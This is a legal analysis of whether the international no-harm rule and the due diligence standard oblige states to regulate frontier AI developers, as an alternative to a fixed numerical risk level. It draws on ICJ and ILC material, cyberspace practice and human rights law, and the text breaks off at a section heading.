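# Due diligence under the no-harm rule as an alternative to a fixed level of AI risk

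## The no-harm rule and the idea of a fixed level of AI risk

Under the no-harm rule of international law, a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to cause serious harm in other states. Tribunals first developed the rule in disputes over the safety of foreigners and, later, over fumes from a Canadian smelter near the US border. Courts have since applied it to shared rivers and the climate. Due diligence is the standard of care they use to judge whether a state has done enough. The rule matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because a few countries host nearly all the companies that build these models, while the models can cause harm almost anywhere.

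Suppose a company trains a model in one country and sells access to it over the internet. A customer in a second country uses it to help design a pathogen, and the outbreak reaches a third. The people who fall ill there had no vote in the country where the company trained the model, and their government had no say in its release. Such harm can also be unintended. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists malfunctions and chains of connected failures, alongside deliberate misuse, as routes to severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which one developer estimates that a model able to help create a new threat as severe as the most dangerous class of biological agents could cause millions of deaths.

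### What a fixed risk level would be

A fixed risk level is an agreed numerical limit on AI risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe. US aviation rules set a similar limit of about one per billion flight hours for failures that would keep a plane from flying on and landing safely.

For AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a number by comparison with nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a meltdown, and argues that the acceptable chance of human extinction must then lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The same article reports what some company heads think the probability is that AI does catastrophic harm to humanity: 10 per cent according to Sundar Pichai of Google, 25 per cent according to Dario Amodei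 of Anthropic. Those guesses carry no date, so they do not compare directly with a yearly limit. But spread 10 per cent evenly over a century and the chance is still about one in a thousand each year, which is 100,000 times the looser end of Russell's range. (Russell concludes that present systems are between 100,000 and a million times too dangerous, and this is one way to reach that figure.)

No major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds stand in for risk without expressing it as a likelihood and a severity of harm. They are also often loosely worded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes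 that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", in the context of biological weapons, identifies the right concern but gives no number that a regulator could enforce consistently. Other proposals do include numbers, such as the possible shared threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations in training described in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, but this threshold would determine which models get attention without measuring how much danger they may carry.

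Proposed caps on AI risk vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for outside assessors to estimate each company's risk and for the US government to cap it. In the project's worked example, this regime lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. The project uses the lower figure as an illustration and does not present it as a tolerable level, but it gives some idea of how much room there is for disagreement. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) presented 166 experts with 98 statements about thresholds. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but it remained unclear which thresholds would be right.

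The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, though these red lines need not be expressed as probabilities. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) still described efforts towards an agreement as being at a very early stage.

States have reasons to resist a fixed global level of AI risk. A state that never accepted the level will deny that it is bound by it. Accepting it would give outsiders a say over how fast a domestic industry may develop, which governments regard as their own business. A limit also has little effect unless someone checks compliance, so foreign inspectors would need close access to chips, models and company secrets. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for strict limits, acknowledges that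 verification risks leaking sensitive information.

### Law that nobody signed

The no-harm rule contains no number, and it already binds states because it belongs to customary international law. This is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. *Identification of customary international law* (2018) gives the usual test for whether a customary rule exists. It was produced by the International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to set down and develop international law. Anyone who asserts a customary rule has to show that there is a general practice among states and that states accept the practice as law (*opinio juris*). Without that acceptance, the practice is only a habit. For example, states roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but no government thinks the law requires it.

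Proving that a rule is custom means collecting evidence. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the main court of the United Nations; it settles disputes between states and answers legal questions from UN bodies. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), it considered whether states have a customary duty to co-operate in protecting the environment. It looked at environmental treaties, the Stockholm and Rio declarations, the related practice of states, and a 1970 General Assembly declaration, whose adoption it treated as a sign of what states accept as law. It also cited earlier rulings by another tribunal. From this evidence, it found that the duty was custom.

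A state is not exempt from a customary duty just because it has signed no AI treaty. But showing that a duty would be sensible does not prove that it exists in customary law. The evidence for the no-harm rule comes largely from pollution, rivers and the protection of foreigners, so anyone applying it to harm caused by software has to argue that it extends that far.

### The rule, the duty and the standard of care

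The no-harm rule grew out of sovereignty. In the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive right over its territory carries an obligation to protect the rights of other states there. *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* (McIntyre, 2020) traces the rule's coverage of private conduct to nineteenth-century claims in which governments had to take reasonable measures to protect foreigners from crimes by private persons. So a government cannot defend itself simply by pleading that a company, not the state, did the damage. The ICJ gave the rule its best-known wording in its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, under which a state's obligation depends largely on what it "knowingly" allows.

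Environmental law has developed the no-harm rule into a more detailed duty of prevention, which obliges a state to act against a risk of significant harm abroad before the harm happens. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders or, at any event, to minimise the risk. The state of origin is the one on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place. An affected state is one where the harm happens or may happen, even if it does not share a border with the state of origin. Harm covers damage to persons, property or the environment.

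The duty covers only "significant" harm, since almost anything a country does has some effect on others. Under the Commission's commentary, significant harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property in another state, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. The commentary also accepts that the threshold involves a value judgment, so harm that one generation considers insignificant may count as significant for the next.

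The 2001 articles are not a treaty, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. They bind a state only so far as they reflect customary international law. Lawyers still treat them as the natural starting point, and much of what follows from the duty of prevention depends on how far they restate existing law.

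A state meets the duty of prevention if it exercises due diligence, meaning the care that one could reasonably expect in its circumstances. The International Court of Justice named the main factors to consider: whether the state took appropriate measures, whether those measures took account of the science and of international standards, what the state was capable of, and whether it assessed risks and notified and consulted other states where that was appropriate.

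Lawyers do not use these terms consistently. Ridings complains in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) that even in the climate proceedings, governments used "prevention principle", "no-harm principle" and "duty of due diligence" in overlapping ways. Ridings leads the ILC's study of the subject, which the Commission took up in 2025 partly because of this inconsistency. Some states treat due diligence as a duty in its own right, especially in arguments about cyberattacks, but whether it binds them there is disputed (UNIDIR, *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, 2026).

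Oyarzábal (2026), another member of the Commission, suggests in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty of prevention as its elaboration in environmental law, and due diligence as the standard for assessing compliance with that duty. Oyarzábal offers this as one workable framing, and the Commission has not adopted it. The framing helps anyone judging a state to separate two similar arguments: that the state had no duty to prevent a particular harm, which concerns the rule, and that it had the duty and met it, which concerns the care it took.

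### Conduct and result

An obligation of conduct is a duty to make proper efforts, while an obligation of result is a duty to achieve an outcome. A lifeguard has an obligation of conduct to watch the water, keep the equipment in order and go in when a swimmer is in trouble. If a swimmer drowns anyway, the lifeguard has not necessarily failed. A caterer who promises a hundred meals by noon has an obligation of result, and delivering only sixty is a failure however hard the kitchen worked.

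States have obligations of both result and conduct, sometimes under one treaty. As the International Court of Justice reads the Paris Agreement on climate change, a state's duty to prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate plan is an obligation of result, so a state without a plan has not met it. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct, and so is the duty of prevention. The Court says states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm as far as possible, but they do not have to succeed in all circumstances.

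When a private firm causes cross-border damage, the state is responsible under the no-harm rule for its own regulation of the firm. In 1986, pollution from the Swiss company Sandoz entered the Rhine and reached countries downstream. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence because it had not prevented the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. If Switzerland's rules and supervision had been adequate, the pollution alone would not have put it in breach.

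A fixed risk level commits a state to a result. If a state agrees to keep the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe below one in 100 million and the true figure is higher, it has missed its target, however diligent its regulators were. Under the duty of prevention, the state is judged on that diligence. Ridings, summarising the climate opinion, says the wrongful act is the failure of diligence itself. On that reading, a careless state may already be in breach before any harm occurs, though what an affected state could do about it at that stage is a harder question.

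The distinction is not absolute. Once care in a given situation clearly requires a specific step, a state either takes that step or does not. As Oyarzábal puts it, performing the required conduct becomes the relevant result. For example, if diligence requires a study of possible harm abroad before a regulator approves an activity, a state that skipped the study cannot plead that it tried.

### What an advisory opinion is worth

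Much of the recent law on due diligence comes from advisory opinions, in which an international court answers a legal question from an authorised body. These opinions are easy to overrate because they are not binding, unlike a judgment, which binds the states that were parties to the case. They can still be influential. The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ for an opinion on climate change in March 2023, and the Court gave it in July 2025 with the support of all fifteen judges. The law firm Freshfields calls it an authoritative interpretation that carries significant weight.

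The customary rules in such an opinion, however, bind states whether or not a court has described them. A government does not break the law merely by ignoring the opinion. But it does have to explain why its reading of the law is better than the Court's, and other courts are likely to start from the Court's reading.

When the International Court of Justice found that the standard of due diligence is "stringent" where the climate is at stake, it cited a 2024 climate opinion by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes under the UN's law of the sea convention. Agreement between the two strengthens the case that this is the law on greenhouse gases. Ridings notes, however, that the opinions dealt only with climate change, so anyone who relies on them for AI is reasoning by analogy and has to defend the analogy.

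### Two questions

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the duty of prevention already obliges a state, in some form, to limit the risks that its AI developers impose on foreigners, even though there is no agreed level of tolerable risk. It extends the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' holding on cross-border environmental damage to any threat to life that arises on a state's territory, including threats from AI. That extension is the contested step. It is also unclear whether a standard of conduct that rises with the risk answers the objections about consent, outside control and inspection, or only postpones them until somebody has to decide whether the state was careful enough.

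The no-harm rule raises questions that have to be answered in order. The first is whether the duty covers harm by AI at all, the second is what triggers it in a particular case, and the third is how much care it requires as the danger grows. Numbers may return at this third step, as they did in disputes over smelter fumes, pulp mill effluent and carbon emissions. Next come the procedures, from studying the possible harm to warning and consulting the states that might suffer it, and then the question of who may declare that a state fell short. The sovereignty objections come last, because their weight against a standard of care depends on who applies it and what they may ask to see.

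## Whether the duty covers harm done by AI

The cases behind the no-harm rule concerned warships, sea mines and smelter fumes. Some lawyers read them as establishing a general duty that each state owes to others, which would cover a new technology as soon as it exists. Others read them as establishing several narrower rules, each for a particular kind of harm, and expect anyone who claims there is a rule for AI to prove that states accept it.

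### The argument for a general rule

Coco and Dias (2024) make the fullest case for the general rule in *'Handle with Care'*. They start from the premise that international obligations are technology-neutral, meaning that a rule applies to tools invented later unless states wrote it for one particular tool. They cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which applied the laws of war to a weapon that did not exist when states worked out many of those laws. Governments took the same view of AI on the battlefield in 2019, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons.

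These examples are not enough to support the argument. The laws of war always covered weapons in general, so they plainly applied to new ones. It is unclear whether the no-harm rule ever covered harm in general, and the fact that it does not distinguish between tools cannot settle that.

The Corfu Channel case is better evidence that the duty extends beyond pollution. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. No treaty in force between the two countries required a warning, so the Court relied on general principles. The most famous authority for the rule therefore concerns a malicious act by an unknown party, which is closer to AI misuse than smelter pollution is.

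Coco and Dias use two rules. The first is the no-harm rule as worded in Corfu Channel. It has no threshold of seriousness, but it applies only if someone acted against a right of the other state and the host state knew, or had reason to know, of the act. The second is the duty of prevention, which they call the no-harm principle. The harm must be significant, but a lawful activity can trigger the duty, and so can a mere risk once science has revealed it.

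They illustrate the Corfu Channel wording with a company in state A that uses facial recognition software on ethnic groups in state B that were missing from the software's training data. They argue that state A should have known this use could violate the rights of people in B, because researchers have documented that AI tends to fail outside its training data. Their examples for the duty of prevention are graver, such as AI that controls power systems in nuclear facilities, where even a slight chance of malfunction calls for the utmost care.

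The chapter, written in 2021, argues that a state breaches either rule only once harm has occurred. That is hard to reconcile with the ICJ's later climate opinion, which treated the lack of diligence itself as the breach, at least in environmental matters.

Dias returned to the subject more cautiously in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* (2025), an article about AI systems that carry out tasks on websites and computers with little supervision. It says international law only "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow such agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. If the duty exists, it would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as governments, and cover an agent's malfunction as well as its misuse. The article names no government that has accepted the duty for AI. It also concedes that state responsibility usually attaches to foreseeable harm,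 which is difficult to apply to systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

### "Physical consequences"

Article 1 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles covers only activities that may cause significant harm across borders "through their physical consequences". The articles cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment, though lawyers often call them environmental law. An explosion that kills villagers across a border is covered even if it does no environmental damage. The ICJ's statements of the customary duty, in its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay and in the climate opinion, concern damage to the environment. Anyone who wants to bring AI under the duty of prevention must therefore show physical harm under the Commission's articles or environmental harm under the ICJ's statements.

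The Commission used the word "physical" to keep the topic manageable and to exclude the harm that one country's monetary or economic policies may do to another. A central bank that raises interest rates can cause hardship abroad, and no government was going to accept a duty to prevent that. The limit was a choice about the scope of the project, and the Commission did not investigate whether customary law has the same limit. Coco and Dias look for support in an earlier stage of the work. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led it in 1983, wrote that nobody had ever meant to reduce the topic to ecology or to any other single kind of physical use of territory. His statement is evidence against the view that the duty is purely environmental, but it does not show that the topic ever extended beyond physical uses.

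Governments have had the articles, including the physical condition, since 2001. Someone who relies on the articles as evidence of customary international law cannot easily drop that condition.

Coco and Dias try to show that the duty already covers some non-physical harm, citing lost revenue after the drawing of a boundary, anxiety over possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating a population. Their evidence is weak. The lost-revenue example comes from one judge's separate opinion in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf. Anxiety about a nuclear accident stems from a physical danger, and relocation usually does too. The examples support the claim that compensation for a physical hazard can include non-physical losses, but they do not show that the duty applies where there is no physical hazard.

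Two treaties give slightly more support. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires states to prevent electrical equipment from disrupting telecommunications in other member states. A 1936 convention on broadcasting requires its parties to stop transmissions that incite war or that damage good international understanding through incorrect statements. Coco and Dias treat both as specific versions of the general rule. A sceptic can answer that governments would not have needed a treaty about false broadcasts if customary law already covered them.

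The Commission's commentary also requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm flow from that quality. This condition may matter more for AI than the word "physical" does. The Commission's example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that stored explosives will blow up, but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war, because that risk does not arise from storing them.

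A frontier model resembles the stockpile when a customer uses it to help make a pathogen, because the harm follows from the customer's decision. When an AI system controls a chemical plant abroad and opens the wrong valve, no such decision comes before the harm, and the case looks more like the explosion. A very strict reading would put even the valve case outside Article 1, because software has no explosive or toxic properties of its own. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's refusal to attach a list of covered activities. The Commission refused partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date, and it observed that risk depends mostly on how and where people carry out an activity.

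AI accidents with physical consequences therefore fit Article 1 reasonably well. Misuse by a third party fits it badly and has to be covered by the wording in Corfu Channel, a case that also involved deliberate harm by someone other than the state.

### A duty of its own, or care owed under other duties

A more basic objection is that international law contains no free-standing duty of diligence, a position Neil McDonald took in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* in 2019. On this view, diligence describes how carefully a state must perform a particular obligation, so anyone who accuses a government of failing in due diligence over AI must also name the obligation it performed carelessly.

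History gives this view some support. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to compensate the United States for the destruction done by the *Alabama* and other ships that British yards had supplied to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. This is a striking precedent for AI because Britain paid for failing to stop private firms from supplying a dangerous product to a foreign customer. However, the duty of diligence in that case belonged to the law of neutrality, under which a country that stays out of a war must not let its territory serve one side. The two governments had also written the standard of diligence into the treaty that set up the arbitration.

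The ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment counts against McDonald's view, because it named an obligation of "every State" without tying it to a particular field. Ridings thinks the Court treated diligence as having crystallised into a duty in its own right. But the obligation protects "the rights of other States", and Ridings asks which rights those are. If they are only the rights that other rules already give, such as a state's right not to have its territory violated, then one would still have to find a particular rule, as McDonald does, to establish the right.

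Academic opinion has drifted towards McDonald's side. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a Cambridge lecture, the Commission's rapporteur described a shift over several decades from diligence as an obligation under customary law to diligence as a standard attached to other obligations (Ridings, 2026). *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) explores whether diligence could instead be a secondary rule. Primary rules set out what states must do, and secondary rules determine when a state is responsible for a breach. If diligence were secondary, a lack of care would bear on responsibility across the whole of international law. The Commission considered something like this while drafting its articles on state responsibility and left it out, and Ridings wonders whether diligence now threatens to bring fault back "through the back door".

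If there is a general duty, someone judging a state's conduct over AI can start with what the state did about the risk. If McDonald is right that there is none, they must first find an obligation that covers the harm in question. Such an obligation may exist for a pandemic but not for widespread false news.

### Cyberspace as the test

States have said little about due diligence for AI, but they have argued for more than a decade about how it applies to cyberspace. Cyberspace is the closest comparison because private parties use software in one country to do harm in another, and the host government may or may not have tried to stop them.

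The UN's main text on the subject is a voluntary norm, worded with "should" rather than "must", that a UN group of government experts agreed on in 2015. Under this norm, a state that knows of an unlawful cyber operation on its territory should not let it continue. A second group added details in 2021. According to a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, a state knows of an operation if it is aware of it or has received notice in good faith. It should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it has no duty to monitor everything that passes through its networks.

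Many governments hold that there is a binding rule in addition to the voluntary one. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands, which have all referred to due diligence in cyberspace as both a principle and an obligation. Japan took the same position in 2021. The African Union and the European Union with its member states issued common positions in 2024 that treat due diligence as part of international law. Their reasoning mostly extends Island of Palmas to the computers on a state's territory. A binding duty also helps a state under attack, which can hold the host government to account for doing nothing without having to prove that it ordered the attack.

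Several governments disagree. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that because states had called due diligence a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough practice to establish a customary rule specific to cyberspace. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced such a rule had formed, and Roy Schöndorf, an Israeli deputy attorney general, said much the same that year. The United States went further in its 2021 submission to the UN, saying it had not found the state practice or acceptance as law that would make due diligence a general obligation.

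The American position matters most here because so many of the leading AI developers are American. How much weight it deserves depends on when the rule formed. A state can escape a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming, but not by objecting only afterwards. An objection in 2021 came more than seventy years too late if the Corfu Channel judgment stated a general rule, but it was in time if each new field needs its own rule. The United States would also have some trouble rejecting the older cases, since it was the claimant in both the *Alabama* and Trail Smelter arbitrations.

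The British argument also has a weakness. Agreeing on a voluntary norm does not repeal existing law on the same subject, and the expert groups presented their norms as standing alongside international law. But states that believed the law already obliged them had an obvious opportunity to say so together in 2015, and they did not.

The argument continued in 2025, at the last session of a UN working group on information security. According to Digital Watch, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft report did not adequately reflect discussions of due diligence. According to IISD, the final report repeated that voluntary norms can reduce risks to peace and noted that AI systems and their training data need to be kept safe and secure. It left the remaining questions to a permanent successor body, the Global Mechanism.

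Many governments accept a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but a smaller group, including the most important state of origin for AI, does not. Even those that accept it mostly describe it as a duty to respond to a known operation. A government could meet that standard by shutting down a server after a complaint, without ever asking a developer to test a model before release. Cyber practice may therefore help to show that the duty covers software, but it does not show that the duty to prevent harm before it occurs also covers it.

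### The Commission's unfinished work

The International Law Commission is the body best placed to settle whether the duty is general, but it has only just started its study. Ridings produced the first report in March 2026, reviewing material from the late nineteenth century onwards. According to UNIDIR, the report proposes to identify elements common to international law in general and to special fields, potentially including information technology.

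The Commission debated the report in July 2026. In a speech on 6 July, Oyarzábal warned against treating environmental and climate law, which have the most detailed practice on diligence, as the template for all other fields. Much of the AI argument depends on this step. He said the result might fit general international law "only through distortion", and he wanted the Commission first to compare fields and find out which elements they share. Such a comparison is difficult. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, abandoned a study of diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields.

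He also left open the possibility of a broader duty of diligence. Several governments, he noted, had argued before the ICJ in the climate proceedings for a duty that would extend beyond environmental harm and have no threshold of significance. He said that if the Commission agrees with those governments, it will have to explain how the new duty relates to the 2001 articles without undermining the articles.

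The ICJ did not adopt the broader duty. It worked out the meaning of diligence while discussing the customary obligation to prevent significant harm to the environment, and Ridings points out that the opinion left the legal character of diligence open. The Court described due diligence as a "standard of conduct" whose content depends on the circumstances and may evolve over time. That description is not specific to climate change, but it only explains how to judge care once a duty exists. A lawyer can use it to assess how a government supervised its AI developers only after establishing from another source that the government had a duty to supervise them.

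The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of leading international lawyers, also confined its August 2025 resolution on prevention and diligence to the environment, specifically to areas beyond every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. Two features are still relevant to AI. The resolution counts a low probability of disastrous impacts as a risk, and it does not limit diligence to relations between neighbouring states, which would suit a technology whose effects may reach every country at once.

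The International Law Commission's 2026 report, adopted on 30 July and issued in September, is unlikely to end the argument. The Commission's drafting committee had not yet produced any text on diligence, according to the Commission's record of the topic. The next election of members is in 2027, so a differently composed Commission will probably have to finish the work. In September, Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, responding to tech leaders' own warnings.

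### Precaution and the right to life

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, avoid much of this dispute in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, where they ask whether states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but they accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is.

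The argument then has two legal parts. The first is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive measures when the harm may be irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden contend that this has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk, not only environmental ones. The second is the right to life in human rights treaties, which forbids states to kill arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from threats that others create. If a state must protect life and may not use uncertainty as a reason to wait, it must regulate AI companies even while experts disagree about the danger.

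Part of the case that the duty covers harm done by AI is well established, since human rights bodies have long held that governments must regulate private companies whose activities endanger life. The UN's human rights office applied this general approach to AI in a June 2026 report. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report sets out states' obligations throughout the lifecycle of AI systems.

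The claim about precaution is much less secure. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's legal contours, and international judges have been cautious about it even in environmental cases. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. In the pulp mills case the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting a treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Calling the principle general law therefore goes further than the courts have, and extending it from damaged ecosystems to machines that escape human control goes further still.

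The argument might survive without precaution, however, because the duty of prevention already covers a small chance of disaster. To protect foreigners, it also needs the premise that people harmed abroad are within the state's jurisdiction, and this is the weakest premise for present purposes. A state owes human rights to people within its jurisdiction. On the ordinary understanding, someone in Nairobi who falls ill because of a model trained in California is not within the jurisdiction of the United States. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that cross-border environmental damage can bring its victims within the jurisdiction of the state of origin, because that state controls the polluting activity. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main civil and political rights treaty, took a similarly wide view in 2018. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights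 refused to extend jurisdiction in this way when young people from Portugal sued more than thirty governments over climate change.

The United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, have accepted the fewest obligations under these human rights treaties. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Inter-American Court interprets, and has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not bind it outside its territory. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

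The gap is less serious for human extinction, the danger that Druzin, Boute and Ramsden have in mind, than for lesser dangers. Extinction would kill the developer's own compatriots too, so a state that protected only them would still have to act, and foreigners would benefit without having any right of their own. This indirect protection does little for foreigners when most of the victims are likely to be abroad, as with an AI-assisted attack on one foreign country.

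### Which harms the duty covers

The disagreements affect some harms more than others, so concrete cases are useful. In each, a company has developed a model in one country and people in another suffer the consequences.

If somebody uses the model to help make and release a pathogen, the resulting illness and death are physical consequences by any definition. They are plausibly environmental harm too, since the ICJ in 1996 described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". The weak point under Article 1 is that the user decides to cause the outbreak, which resembles deciding to fire a stockpiled weapon. The Corfu Channel wording covers that decision if the government knew enough. McDonald's demand for a particular rule is easier to meet here than anywhere else. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to prevent the development of biological weapons on its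 territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to prohibit private groups from making them and others from assisting. These rules bear most directly on the country where someone makes the pathogen. It is debatable whether the ban on assistance also obliges the AI company's country to police a general-purpose model, but that is a narrower question than whether any rule applies.

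The duty covers damage to a power grid almost as clearly, provided the damage is physical. Burnt-out transformers and the deaths of hospital patients in a blackout are physical consequences, even if code caused them. An AI system that runs part of a foreign grid and fails by accident comes close to the Commission's idea of a hazardous activity. If a hacker uses a model to attack the grid, the dispute over cyberspace applies in full, and the United States would probably deny that any general duty applies. It is doubtful that the duty covers an outage of a few hours that breaks nothing, partly because such an outage may not count as significant harm.

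Data theft is much harder to bring under the duty. Coco and Dias hold that a state is liable if someone on its territory uses AI to extract private information from another country and causes significant harm. But the loss has no physical consequence, so Article 1 does not cover it, and their examples of other non-physical harm are too weak to support their claim. Under the Corfu Channel wording, the victim state would have to show that the theft was contrary to its rights. International law contains no general ban on espionage, so a government whose own spies might lawfully have taken the same files has difficulty explaining which of its rights a private thief infringed. The victim state has a stronger case if the thief also disables the systems or if the data belongs to individuals whose privacy a treaty protects.

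The duty has the least support where the harm comes from disinformation. Coco and Dias rely on the origins of the no-harm rule, which include old disputes over hostile propaganda, and on the broadcasting convention of 1936. They also argue that campaigns about elections or medical treatment can undermine a country's right to run its own affairs and its people's right to health. But violating the first of these rights is generally understood to require some form of coercion, and persuading voters with false stories may not amount to it. A duty to stop speech that harms another state would also conflict with freedom of expression, and authoritarian governments would have every reason to invoke it against critics abroad. If a model's false medical advice led people in another country to take something poisonous and die, the harm would be physical and the case for the duty stronger, but the link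 between the developer's state and the deaths would run through the people who passed on the advice and those who believed it.

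## What triggers the duty: place, knowledge and seriousness

The no-harm rule does not require a state to guard against every instance worldwide of the harms it covers. According to UNIDIR, diligence depends in practice on whether the state has power over the source of the risk and whether it knows of or anticipates the risk. The duty of prevention also requires the possible harm to be serious enough. These conditions are harder to check for AI than for a smelter, which stands in one country and blows visible smoke over its neighbour's crops.

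### Place

The International Law Commission links a state to an activity through territory, jurisdiction or control. A state must take preventive measures for risky activities on its territory. If another state also claims authority over those activities, the territorial claim prevails. Jurisdiction extends to activities elsewhere that international law authorises the state to regulate, such as those of a ship flying its flag on the high seas. Control covers governments that exercise power without a legal right to it. The Commission's example is Namibia, where the ICJ held that South Africa was still answerable to other states even though its presence there was unlawful.

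This idea of control is narrower than the one common in discussions of AI. A government that can cut off a foreign developer's chip supply has great influence over that developer, but it does not govern the place where the developer works.

Suppose a company has its engineers in state A and runs its model in a data centre in state B. A customer in state C uses the model, and people in state D suffer the harm. D is the affected state, but A, B and C each have part of the activity on their territory, so the priority of territory does not single one out. The Commission's definition of a state of origin at least covers A, because it includes the state where people plan an activity as well as the state where they carry it out. A company that designs a training run in California and runs it on servers in the Gulf has planned it in the United States.

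Where several states have jurisdiction, the Commission expects each to comply individually and, when appropriate, all of them to comply jointly. None can use another's failure as an excuse, but their powers differ. A can require tests and safeguards before the company offers the model to anyone. B can make the data centre's operator check who its customers are, and C can investigate the user. If the model malfunctions, A could have taken most of the useful precautions. If a known criminal misuses it, C may bear more of the responsibility.

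*Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) recounts how the Bhopal disaster affected the drafting of the 2001 articles, which Pemmaraju saw through to completion. The gas escaped from an Indian chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. The people harmed were in India, so the harm did not cross a border, but developing countries saw that a host government might have no means of discovering the risks of a plant run by a foreign multinational. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, who then led the work, proposed that a state should have duties only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. A later draft presumed that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developing countries objected to that too, and the final articles do not include the presumption.

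A country that hosts servers for a foreign AI company can make the same argument. It knows how much electricity the data centre uses, but it may not know what the models running there can do. The argument is weaker for a wealthy government that sought the data centre and could have demanded information as a condition of the building permit.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, people in other countries can run copies. Perrigo (2026) notes in the TIME article *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes strip out such models' guardrails and that the models are very hard to control after release. The developer's state is the state of origin for the publication. When people elsewhere run copies, their own states become states of origin for what they do.

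UNIDIR reads Corfu Channel as requiring a real possibility that reasonable action by the territorial state could prevent or reduce the harm. For the developer's state, that possibility exists mostly before publication. Afterwards, it can order download sites on its territory to remove the files, and it can warn other governments, but it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

The duty of prevention continues for as long as the activity does. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge can reveal a weakness nobody had noticed. A continuing duty suits a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because a government can order the developer to change it or switch it off. If researchers find a dangerous ability in a published model a year after its release, the government has far fewer options.

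### What Albania must have known

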